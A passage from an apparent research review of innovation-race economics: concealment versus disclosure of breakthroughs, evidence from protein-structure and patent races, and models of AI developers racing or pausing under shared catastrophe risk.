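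Kocourek also found that firms do better when they can choose whether to reveal a breakthrough than when they must reveal it or cannot. His result concerns the firms' own profits, but disclosure requirements can also have drawbacks for society. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies a different kind of race, in which firms compete to be first to invest in a risky project. It finds that policies promoting disclosure by all firms may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

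A rival could also respond to news of a breakthrough by changing what it works on. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) modelled firms that can either develop a product with an old method or search for a faster one. Suppose the old method takes five years on average, while the new one takes two and a half years to find and one more to use. A firm that believes nobody has the new method should search for it. But if its competitor already has the method and will probably finish within a year or so, searching gives the firm a 14.3% chance of winning, compared with 16.7% if it uses the old method. By hiding its discovery, the leader can keep its rival searching when the old method would give the rival a better chance.

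The leader gains only 2.4 percentage points from this deception, and it loses the fee that the rival would have paid to license the new method. In this example, hiding is profitable only if the prize is more than 29 times a firm's annual spending. That figure assumes the strongest form of prior-use defence, which always lets a firm keep using a method it discovered independently, whoever holds the patent. With a weaker defence, hiding is riskier because the rival might find the method and patent it.

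Kim and Poggi found that firms share their discoveries when the prize is moderate but hide them when both the prize and this protection are large enough. Of these models, theirs most directly supports the idea that a winner-take-all prize leads to concealment. An AI developer effectively has full protection if it can keep using its own training method no matter who else announces it. But the argument also requires that rivals would have a better plan available if they knew about the hidden discovery, and it is less clear that rival AI developers would have one.

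Firms can also mislead each other about failures. Kocourek cites a model by Akcigit and Liu in which a firm that has abandoned a dead end says nothing, so that its rival will waste money on the same idea. A developer may therefore be secretive even when it has no breakthrough to hide.

### When publication wins the prize

A breakthrough doesn't always lead to a larger prize later. In academic science, the first to publish usually gets the credit, and that may be the only prize. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) studies researchers who make discoveries in private and then decide how long to work on them before publishing. A more developed finding is worth more, but the researcher gets nothing if someone else publishes first.

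In the simplest version, a rival makes discoveries at a constant rate, and a researcher should publish when the percentage growth rate of their finding's value drops to that rate. Suppose the value grows in proportion to the time spent on the finding, for up to a year. A researcher with no rival would wait the full year. If a rival makes such a discovery every six months on average, the best wait is six months, and if every two months, it is two months.

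Competition leads people to disclose discoveries sooner, but lowers the quality of what they disclose. Charles Darwin had spent years on a full account of natural selection when, in 1858, he received a paper from Alfred Russel Wallace with much the same theory. He then decided to publish a short sketch of his own.

This order is the reverse of the one in Song and Zhao's race, where firms disclose early successes and hide later ones. Disclosure ends the competition in the race that Bobtcheff and colleagues studied, but in Song and Zhao's it gives a rival the means to compete for something bigger. An AI company that has a better coding assistant and wants to win customers before a rival does is in a position similar to Darwin's. One that expects its new system to help it build a decisive successor is closer to Song and Zhao's firms.

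Secrecy can also give researchers the time they need to improve their work. If two researchers each knew that the other had just made the same discovery, both would publish immediately. Secrecy leaves each unsure whether she has an active rival, so both can take some time before publishing. An AI developer could use that time for safety tests.

But hiding one's actions can have the opposite effect. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two firms that investigate whether a risky project is worth launching, when neither can see whether the other has already launched. They fear being second more than they would if launches were visible, so they tend to investigate less. If they start out fairly optimistic, they may decide at once without investigating, even if the information is free, because any delay gives the rival a chance to launch first.

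### Spoiling and bluffing

A firm that is behind may publish its results to reduce what the leader can win. Patent offices grant patents only for new inventions, so a published result makes it harder for anyone to patent something similar. This is called defensive publication. *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti, 2000) gives the usual explanation, which is that firms do it to protect work they don't plan to patent. But a follower can also use it to delay a leader that is close to a patentable result. Gill cites a calculation that one in six patents issued to IBM between 1996 and 2001 referred to earlier disclosures in IBM's own technical journal.

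An AI developer that has fallen behind could do something similar by giving away a model or a method, leaving the leader with less to sell. This works only if the follower has something good enough to give away, and the follower loses whatever it could have earned from it.

A leader, or a firm pretending to be one, may instead exaggerate its progress to deter rivals. Software firms have long announced products well before they were ready, and people call those that arrive very late or never "vaporware". Gill reports a study by Bayus and colleagues of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. At least six months passed between announcement and launch for 60% of them, and at least a year for 22%. Delays alone don't prove bluffing, since honest firms also miss their dates, but competitors accused Microsoft of announcing software it had not yet developed.

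Gill and Kocourek both assume that firms can't lie about their progress. If firms can lie, rivals will believe an announcement only if enough firms tell the truth. Suppose one firm in four has a real breakthrough and announces it, and a rival quits only if it thinks an announcement is at least 50% likely to be true. Bluffing can then work only if no more than a third of the firms without a breakthrough try it. If more do, most announcements are false and the rival ignores them all, so firms with a real breakthrough must find a way to prove it.

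A bluff also makes sense only when the truth would have made the rival give up. If the rival would respond to a real breakthrough by working harder, a false claim will make it work harder too, and the bluffer will have no lead. Some competitors may want that reaction. Mahnken (2020) observes in *Selective Disclosure* that armed forces conceal new weapons to delay an adversary's response, but also reveal them to influence a competitor, for example by provoking it into spending. An AI company has little reason to want its rivals to spend more on AI, unless it can steer them towards something useless.

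### What an AI developer would need to estimate

The variables in Song and Zhao's race all have rough counterparts in AI. The first reward, *p*₁, is the funding, recruits and customers a developer attracts by showing what its system can do. The final prize, *p*₂, is the value of a lasting lead, and *μ* is the rate at which the leader can turn its present advantage into that lasting lead. *H* is the rate at which a rival would match the gain without help. Proof that such a system is possible counts as a spillover.

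The first reward may be smaller than it looks, because a developer can collect some of it in private. It could show the system to a few investors under a confidentiality agreement, or to a researcher it wants to hire. Customers are harder to win that way. In the example with a rival three months behind, disclosing was worth 70 and hiding about 67. If the developer can earn 15 of the 20 points of *p*₁ privately, hiding is worth 73 and becomes the better choice.

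The median stay at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been about seven weeks. If rivals would match a hidden gain equally fast, *H* is about 5 a year. With *μ* still at 0.5, hiding the gain beats full disclosure only if the final prize is more than about ten times the reward for announcing. Rivals might take longer than seven weeks to match a hidden gain, though, because companies on the index could learn from each other's releases.

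A developer that expects a permanent lead could easily think the final prize is that large. In the earlier example of a model that brings in an extra $20 billion a year, a permanent lead was worth about 74 times as much as a seven-week lead. If these are the two rewards, the developer should hide its breakthrough, even though rivals are only weeks behind.

The developer could still announce the result and hide the method. With these figures, that is the better choice as long as the news increases the rivals' rate of catching up by less than about 18%. This margin is much narrower than in the earlier examples because the reward for announcing is now so small compared with the prize it puts at risk. A large enough prize can lead a developer to hide even the existence of a gain, if the news would help its rivals at all.

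How much news of a breakthrough would help rivals depends on what they already believe. If rivals spend in proportion to their confidence, proof that such a system can be built would raise their spending by 18% if they had previously put the chance of success at about 85%. Developers that had doubts, or had put most of their money into a different approach, would learn much more from the news than those already almost certain it could be done. A sudden capability gain is by definition larger than rivals expected, so news of it is more likely to change their plans than news of ordinary progress.

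## What patents, science and prize contests show about speed and secrecy

Rivalry could make researchers hurry, hide their results, or both, and economists have looked for each effect in real races. Good evidence is scarce, partly because researchers who lose a race often abandon the project and leave no record. Some of the best evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

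### How competition affects speed and quality

Structural biologists share their results through the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It records the dates when a team collected its experimental data and deposited the finished structure, along with objective scores for how well the structure fits the data.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to test an extended version of Bobtcheff and colleagues' model of when to publish. They added a decision about how much to invest in starting a project. In their model, the most promising proteins attract the most competitors, so scientists rush that work the most and do it least well.

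To measure promise, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using only facts that scientists could have known beforehand. Their predictions explained about 18% of the variation in the structures' actual citation ranks. In a sample of 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories, they compared those at the 90th percentile of the predicted ranking with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams, though the chance was still only about 10%. Teams finished the more promising structures two and a half months, or 11%, sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

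The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of the molecule, to account for the possibility that promising proteins are harder to solve. Most of the gap also remained when they compared each lead scientist's projects with one another, although the difference in speed was then too small to distinguish from chance.

Hill and Stein's most useful comparison is with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to care about being first. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins, whereas competing scientists spent less time on them. From this difference, Hill and Stein estimated that competition cut more than four months, or 20%, from work on the most promising structures and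 lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The true effects could be larger, because the structural genomics groups may compete a little too.

Competing scientists still took longer than the structural genomics groups to deposit their structures after collecting the data, by more than a year on average, and this was true at every level of promise. One reason is that the structural genomics groups tended to work on simpler proteins. Another is that competing scientists usually wait to deposit until they have a paper ready to submit. A reward for publishing first speeds up research on a contested problem, but it also gives scientists a reason to keep their data private until they can claim the reward.

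Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined that they had preliminary results for a project. Those told that another team was very probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The biologists who expected a rival also scored 3.4% lower on an index of planned quality checks, with cuts of 5% to 10% for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the key experiments. Planned time fell by much more than planned checks, so these scientists presumably also planned to work harder or put other projects aside. A larger version, with 8,237 researchers across several sciences, gave similar results. However, only about one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and their answers may not match what they would do in practice.

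About 35% of the structures from competing laboratories are too blurred to meet a common standard for designing drugs. Later teams eventually recover about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually have to repeat the whole experiment, which costs around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. Rushing would do less harm in a field where the next team could build directly on the rushed work.

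### What second place is worth

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what scientists get when another team publishes first. Scientists often talk as if they get nothing. The Protein Data Bank hides each new structure for two to six months after a team deposits it, until about the time the team's paper appears. If two teams deposit the same structure during that period, neither can have copied the other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

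The penalty for losing a race was modest. The beaten teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top-ten journal. Their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, or 44% of the pair's combined total. The losing scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations, and novices lost about twice as much as veterans.

The scientists expected much worse. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents on average put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, while the true figure was about 3%. They also expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner, or 29% of the pair's combined citations.

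In Lee and Wilde's model, this mistake can make rivals work faster than would maximise their joint profit. With the same costs and total prize as before, two rivals who expect the real split of 56 to 44 would each work at a success rate of 0.20 a year, below the 0.27 that would maximise their joint profit. If they expect a split of 71 to 29, the rate rises to 0.35. These rates are only illustrative, because the loser in the model receives its share without doing any more work, and citations aren't the only reward for a discovery.

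Reputation also affects how credit is divided. A well-known laboratory received 65% of the citations when it beat an obscure one, and 54% when it lost to one. A leading AI company might likewise lose less by coming second than a newcomer would.

Teams that learned they had lost while they were still working took 1.4 years longer to get from data to deposit than teams beaten after depositing. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since the teams beaten later had by definition already finished. But the teams beaten early also changed their work by adding more structures, writing more about what the protein does, and more often using the winner's published structure to help solve their own. The winner's publication therefore gave its rivals both a reason to change direction and technical help. Teams that gave up entirely are missing from this sample, so we can't tell from it how often the news made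 people quit.

### How companies respond to rivals

Companies are harder to study than scientists because they rarely publish what they spend on each project. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein name just three notable field studies of innovation races: Cockburn and Henderson (1994), Lerner (1997), and Thompson and Kuhn (2020).

Josh Lerner studied makers of computer disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s and found that companies behind the leader were the most likely to improve their products. But in Grossman and Shapiro's model of a two-stage race, the leader always works harder. The results may differ because, as Reinganum pointed out, a leader gains less from replacing its own profitable product. Competition in disk drives also had no fixed end, so a follower could still overtake the leader.

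Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson examined internal records from large drug companies and found that each company's research investment was only weakly related to its rivals'. They attributed most of the variation in investment to other causes, such as new scientific opportunities and differences in the companies' abilities. When several companies increase spending together, they may therefore be responding to a discovery that made the work more promising, rather than to each other.

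Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn studied companies that tried to patent the same idea at about the same time, and found that the winners did more follow-on research, so winning one race can affect the next. In a laboratory experiment by Yves Breitmoser, Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo, players competed in a race with no fixed end. They invested most when they were close together, and in most versions of the game one player eventually took a lasting lead. This fits the suggestion that perpetual races may produce one dominant firm, although laboratory players risk only small sums and can't hire away a rival's engineers.

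### How companies protect what they invent

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of managers of research laboratories in American manufacturing. Of the 3,240 laboratories surveyed, 1,478 replied. The main results are based on 1,165 of those replies and leave out the smallest firms. Managers estimated the share of their recent innovations for which each kind of protection had been effective.

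For new products, secrecy and being early to market scored highest, at just over 50% each, and patents scored lowest of the main methods. For new manufacturing processes, secrecy scored clearly highest, which makes sense because outsiders can buy a product but rarely see inside the factory. Makers of computers and communications equipment relied mainly on being early to market, while semiconductor companies relied on both that and secrecy.

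Secrecy also seemed to have become much more important. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries with a similar survey from 1983. In the earlier survey, secrecy was not among the top two ways of protecting products in any of those industries. By 1994, it was in the top two in 24 of them, though Cohen and colleagues didn't know why. The surveys used different scales, so the size of the change is uncertain, but secrecy also ranked far above patents in a separate 1995 survey. The pattern isn't universal, as Japanese managers who answered the same questions rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods.

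Much of this secrecy is about methods, since a company can't sell a new chip while hiding that it exists. Cohen and colleagues suggested that firms may keep an invention secret until launch, then rely on patents, marketing or a head start. The survey also didn't compare firms in close races with firms that had no serious rival, so it can't show that racing causes secrecy.

Some companies avoid patents because patenting an invention reveals too much to rivals. When managers were surveyed about the last invention they had decided not to patent, 24% gave disclosure as their main reason. About as many cited the ease with which rivals could design a legal alternative. Disclosure can make this second problem worse by showing competitors what they need to design around. In Britain, only about 4% of companies that do research and report an innovation apply for a patent.

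Companies that do apply for patents seem fairly willing to have their inventions made public before the patent is granted. Until late 2000, the US patent office kept each application secret until it granted the patent. Since then, it has published applications 18 months after filing, but applicants who don't seek protection abroad can opt out. In 2001, patents took an average of 38 months to grant, so opting out typically added another 20 months of secrecy. Only about 15% of the successful applicants who could opt out did so. Small inventors opted out about as often as large companies, although opponents of the new rule had expected small inventors to need secrecy most. Small inventors also rarely opted out for their most influential inventions. Among the 198 small-inventor patents in the top 1% by citations, just one had stayed secret until the office granted it.

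Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde, who studied these choices, took them as evidence that inventors prefer to disclose. Written Description (2012), a blog about patent law, suggested that many may simply have accepted the default. Small inventors in particular may not have known they had to request secrecy when they filed. This explanation is less convincing for the most valuable inventions, because their owners had the most reason to read the form carefully.

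A more serious limitation is that the companies keenest on secrecy never apply for a patent. If firms keep their largest inventions secret, as Anton and Yao's theory predicts, patent data will omit those inventions. The applicants had also secured priority over later filers, so they could publish with little risk of losing the patent and use the publication to attract investors or buyers. An AI developer that announces a new capability has no comparable right to stop others from building the same thing.

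### Opening up the work during a contest

Surveys and patent records can't show what would have happened under a different disclosure rule. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, tested this by running the same contest under different rules. According to Joho the Blog's *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014), they used the programming contest site TopCoder and set a computational biology problem for a medical school. The contest lasted two weeks, a computer scored each entry, and the standard version had a prize at the end of each week. Boudreau and Lakhani (2013), in *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results*, report 733 participants. They matched contestants by skill and randomly assigned them to one of three disclosure rules.

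Boudreau and Lakhani's main comparison is between a contest where people could study one another's solutions during the contest and one where solutions became public only at the end. Many people in the open contest read large numbers of submissions, including some who never submitted anything themselves. Performance there rose smoothly and entries eventually clustered around the best score, but contestants tried fewer approaches than in the closed contest.

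Boudreau and Lakhani found that when solutions stayed private until the end of the contest, more people took part, and they worked harder and experimented independently. This produced a wider range of ideas. Secrecy preserved the reward for having a good idea, but it also meant that a good deal of the extra effort went into weaker ones.

Boudreau and Lakhani concluded that sharing work during a contest is probably better when people already know an approach that works, while sharing it only at the end may be better when nobody does. For AI, this suggests that sharing methods would speed up progress most after a breakthrough has shown which approach to improve. Before then, sharing might slow progress by leading everyone to try the same idea.

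Contestants in the open version could see working solutions. Many prediction contests instead have a public leaderboard, which shows everyone's scores but not their methods. This is much closer to an AI company publishing its benchmark results. Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall studied contests on the website Kaggle and found that a leaderboard improved the results on average. If AI developers respond the same way, announcing a score will tend to speed up the field even when the method stays secret. But an unusually large lead could still make some competitors give up, and a sudden capability gain would be one of the developments most likely to have that effect.

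### How closely these races resemble AI development

Each setting shares some features with AI development and lacks others.

| | Reward for being first | Ease of copying | Can rivals see progress? | Legal protection | Danger to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Slightly over half the citations | Easy after publication | Rarely, before publication | None for the discovery itself | Mostly wasted research money |
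| Manufacturing | A temporary advantage in most industries | Often possible | Products yes, processes rarely | Patents, often weak | Varies by product |
| US patent applicants | Exclusive rights for a limited time | Rivals must design an alternative | Usually after 18 months | Strong by comparison | Varies by invention |
| Programming contests | A few thousand dollars | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | The contest rules | Almost none |
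| AI development | Possibly enormous | Rivals often catch up in weeks or months | Only what developers release or report | Limited | Possibly catastrophic |

Structural biology is probably the best guide to how racing affects AI developers' speed. Rivals in the field work towards similar goals, mostly without seeing one another's work, and often overestimate how much they would lose by coming second. If scientists cut corners to win slightly more than half the credit, AI developers who expect a far larger prize would probably cut more. The effect may not grow in proportion to the prize, though, because a company already working at full speed can't go much faster.

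Crystallographers, who solve most of these structures, also have a reason to be secretive. Historians cited by Hill and Stein trace their secrecy to experiments that are expensive to carry out but easy to imitate. AI developers have a similar reason, because training a large model is expensive and a rival that learned which methods worked could skip many of the failures. But the scientists have an incentive to publish that a company lacks, because they get no credit for a structure until they share it.

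A way of training AI models is more like a manufacturing process than a product, because customers can use the finished system without seeing how the company made it. Patents protect processes poorly, partly because it is hard to catch a rival using one in private, and the same would be true of many training methods. So the survey gives good reason to expect AI companies to hide their methods whether or not they think the winner will take all.

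There is much less evidence on hiding a capability itself. These studies would not detect a company that successfully concealed a breakthrough and never patented or sold it. The Protein Data Bank is unusual because it later reveals hidden progress, but the delay between deposit and release is usually only a few months. None of the studies follows a competitor that suddenly moved far ahead and then chose whether to tell anyone.

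These races also posed little danger to anyone outside them. The closest example of such danger in Hill and Stein is AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which some volunteers accidentally received half a dose. Hill and Stein think extreme time pressure probably caused the mistake, which made scientists less confident in the trial's results. Researchers can replace a bad protein structure with a better one, though doing so costs money. Those who hurried these projects were risking their own reputations and other people's money, so their behaviour is little evidence of what they would do if losing control of the work could harm everyone, including themselves.

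## How shared danger and hidden progress affect the decision to race or slow down

The loser of a patent race wastes its research budget, but an AI system that escaped its developer's control could ruin everyone, including the winner. Several researchers have added this shared risk to models of racing. The risk gives every developer a reason to slow down, but a developer that slows down alone may lose the race and suffer the disaster anyway.

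### Cutting corners to finish first

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI is safe, and if the AI is unsafe, every team gets nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 minus its "enmity". A rival's safe victory is therefore worth nothing to a team with an enmity of 1, and half as much as its own to a team with an enmity of 0.5.

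Suppose two teams have abilities of 0.9 and 0.7, both know this, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team took more care than 0.2, the weaker one could beat it by taking almost none. So the stronger team takes care of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, it can double its care to 0.4. The weaker team would then have to take less care than 0.2 to win, and it would rather have a 40% chance that its rival wins safely. In both cases, the care the leader can take without losing is proportional to its lead, so a jump that widens the lead makes this race safer if both teams can see it.

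Armstrong and colleagues also concluded, surprisingly, that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The table shows their model's results for two teams whose abilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Average risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Average risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 56% |
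| Both teams' abilities | 67% | 42% |

Risk is lowest when teams know nothing about either side's ability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. However, AI developers usually know a good deal about their own systems, so the last two rows are more relevant to them. In this example, also learning the rival's ability never raises the average risk, and it reduces the risk at the lower level of enmity.

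The risk differs greatly between close races and uneven ones, which the averages don't show. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with an ability of 0.9 that knows nothing about its rival runs a 40% risk. If it learns that the rival's ability is 0.2, it can take full care and the risk disappears, but if it learns that the rival's ability is 0.85, the risk rises to 90%.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology, under the same three conditions of unknown, private and public information. Races in this model are usually more dangerous when they are more "decisive", meaning that a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. Armstrong and colleagues' race is as decisive as possible, since the team with the higher score always wins.

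Firms may even race when they would prefer that nobody built the technology. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that above a critical market size, firms race to build human-level general AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for example, that winning without a disaster is worth 100, every firm loses 200 in a disaster, and whoever builds the system has a 40% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth −20 on average, but losing to a rival that builds the same system is worth −80, so a firm that expects its rival to go ahead would rather win.

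### When restraint can hold

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. (Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 paper on leapfrogging in patent races.) Their model has four parts:

- Each firm develops at a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is the total of its past progress.
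- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* whatever the firms do. This speed is less than 1, so a firm can outrun it.
- There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at a hazard rate that may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
- A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at a rate of *e* to the power *αA* − *βB*. Its own progress helps it more than its rival's progress hurts it, so *α* is larger than *β*.

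In one example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5, the discount rate is 3, and the hazard rate is a constant 0.8 above the threshold. Both firms start at the threshold. If they pace themselves to stay on it, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 without any danger, and each firm's future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 times its current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1 but the hazard applies, so each firm's future is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.357 times its current rate of profit, which is less than if both had paced themselves.

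Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem shows when they can do so. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy alone. With a constant hazard, the result depends on two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.5 in the example, permanent pacing can't last. Racing together adds 0.5 to the growth of profits, which outweighs the danger, and a firm can secure at least the value of joint racing by racing whatever its rival does.
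- Between 0.5 and (1 − *g*)*α*, or 1.0, both pacing and racing are equilibria. The firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does best to race too.
- Above 1.0, pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing isn't. A leader now gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never will.

The hazard of 0.8 is in the middle range, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If one firm slows down while level with a rival that keeps racing, it falls behind without removing the danger, because the rival then determines how far capability gets ahead of safety.

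Greater danger and faster progress on safety both make restraint easier in this model. If the threshold rises at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and a hazard of 0.8 is enough to rule out the racing equilibrium. Patience also makes restraint easier if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

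A large lead can prevent restraint, however. In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. With the numbers above, a leader at the threshold waits if its lead is less than about 0.17 units of capability. With a larger lead, it races for ever, because waiting would give away too much profit. A jump that takes both firms well above the threshold also prevents restraint. Firms that are level will pause to let safety catch up only if they are less than about 0.05 units above the threshold. Beyond that, they would be exposed to the danger for so long during the pause that pausing would not be worth the lost growth.

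In Fudenberg and colleagues' 1983 model, a leader far enough ahead could relax because its rival would quit. In the new model, the follower never quits, the race has no finish line, and a wider lead always brings more profit. So whether a sudden gain leads a developer to slow down depends on whether any lead is large enough to guarantee a win.

### How long progress can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag to the model. A firm's capability becomes visible to its rival, and begins to affect profits and danger, only after a fixed time *L*. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but it can't catch up.

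In the example, racing in secret against a rival that is still pacing is worth

1/2.3 − (1/2.3 − 1/2.8) × *e*^(−2.3*L*).

The 2.3 combines discounting, profit growth and danger while the rival is still pacing, and the 2.8 combines them once the rival races. The formula gives 0.357, the value of ordinary joint racing, when there is no lag, and approaches 0.435 as the lag grows. It reaches 0.40, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 0.35, so pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than that. Lags are in units of model time, and the model doesn't specify their length in months.

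The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the danger:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | Pacing never lasts |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.8, the gain from cheating can be small. With a lag of 0.5, a firm gets 0.410 by racing secretly, only about 2.5% more than by pacing. But both firms have the same incentive, and if both race secretly, each gets 0.357.

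In this model, a developer gains from speeding up secretly because its rival is holding back. A leader therefore has more to fear from its rivals' response to a sudden capability gain if they have been holding back so far.

Hiding progress can also prevent cooperation that a firm would have preferred. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it. If that shortens the lag from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example, pacing becomes possible and each firm can earn 12% more than it would from joint racing. But joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so pacing still requires firms to expect restraint from each other.

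### Whether to stop first

The heads of some AI companies have said they would slow down if their rivals did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model of two firms to study why that might not be enough. Each firm can only decide when to stop developing for good. The danger comes from development and ends once both firms have stopped. After stopping, each firm keeps earning profits from what it has built.

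When firms can immediately see each other stop, they stop no later than the point where a firm would stop even if it expected its rival to make no more progress. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, the firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger in the meantime. In one of the paper's examples, when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. (This doesn't conflict with the limit of 0.35 above, because the two papers' time units aren't comparable.) With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer to stop second. When news travels fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

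Faster news can backfire when firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh allow for the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever happens. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. With the same numbers as before, three outcomes are possible:

- If the average delay is more than about 2.3 time units, both willing firms may stop at once, although racing for ever is also an equilibrium.
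- If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. News now travels fast enough that each firm would rather wait for proof than stop on trust, but not fast enough for either to stop first.
- If it is shorter than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two willing firms no longer race for ever with certainty.

Faster news can do this damage only when firms severely distrust each other. In the example, each firm must put the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 12%. Even modest trust is enough to make faster news helpful, because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race to disaster.

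### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In Gan's model, a race between three companies lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much safer an extra month of delay must make the world before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, companies accept another month if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing company demands 8.3 points, or 33 times as much:

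- 0.25 points come from discounting, the ordinary cost of receiving profits later.
- 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.
- 7.5 points come from the better odds of winning the prize.

The share of the danger attributed to the prize depends on which of these causes is removed first. If the prize first stops depending on arrival dates, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company first counts all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and the prize accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. The prize's average share across the two orders is 65%.

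The prize matters less if the technology is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the two figures fall to 69% and 20%, with an average of 44%. More than half of the gap then comes from companies ignoring the danger they impose on each other, so they would move too fast even if finishing first brought no special reward.

Gan also varies how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, which is close to what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. The race takes 29 months and carries a 49% risk at half the baseline sensitivity, compared with just under 15 months and an 81% risk at twice the baseline. In this model, even a partial move away from winner-take-all competition would make the race much longer and less risky.

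One company's restraint achieves much less. If one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the other two reduce capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%. A common rule also has limits. To stretch the period to 69 months, companies would have to cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the best version would still leave a 47% risk. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it won't slow the race.

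Most of these numbers rest on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% risk are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the prize's sensitivity to match an assumed level of racing, but no sensitivity can produce that level if a full-speed race takes less than about 13 months or carries a risk below about 12%. The direction of the results is more robust than their size. For example, when the length of the race is doubled to 36 months, the prize still accounts for an average of 69% of the gap.

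### People racing in an experiment

The models assume that firms calculate their best strategy perfectly, but people may copy an opponent or panic when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with online volunteers playing as companies.

Of the 471 people recruited for the experiment, 340 completed it. In each round, two players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players shared it. A winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share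 of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

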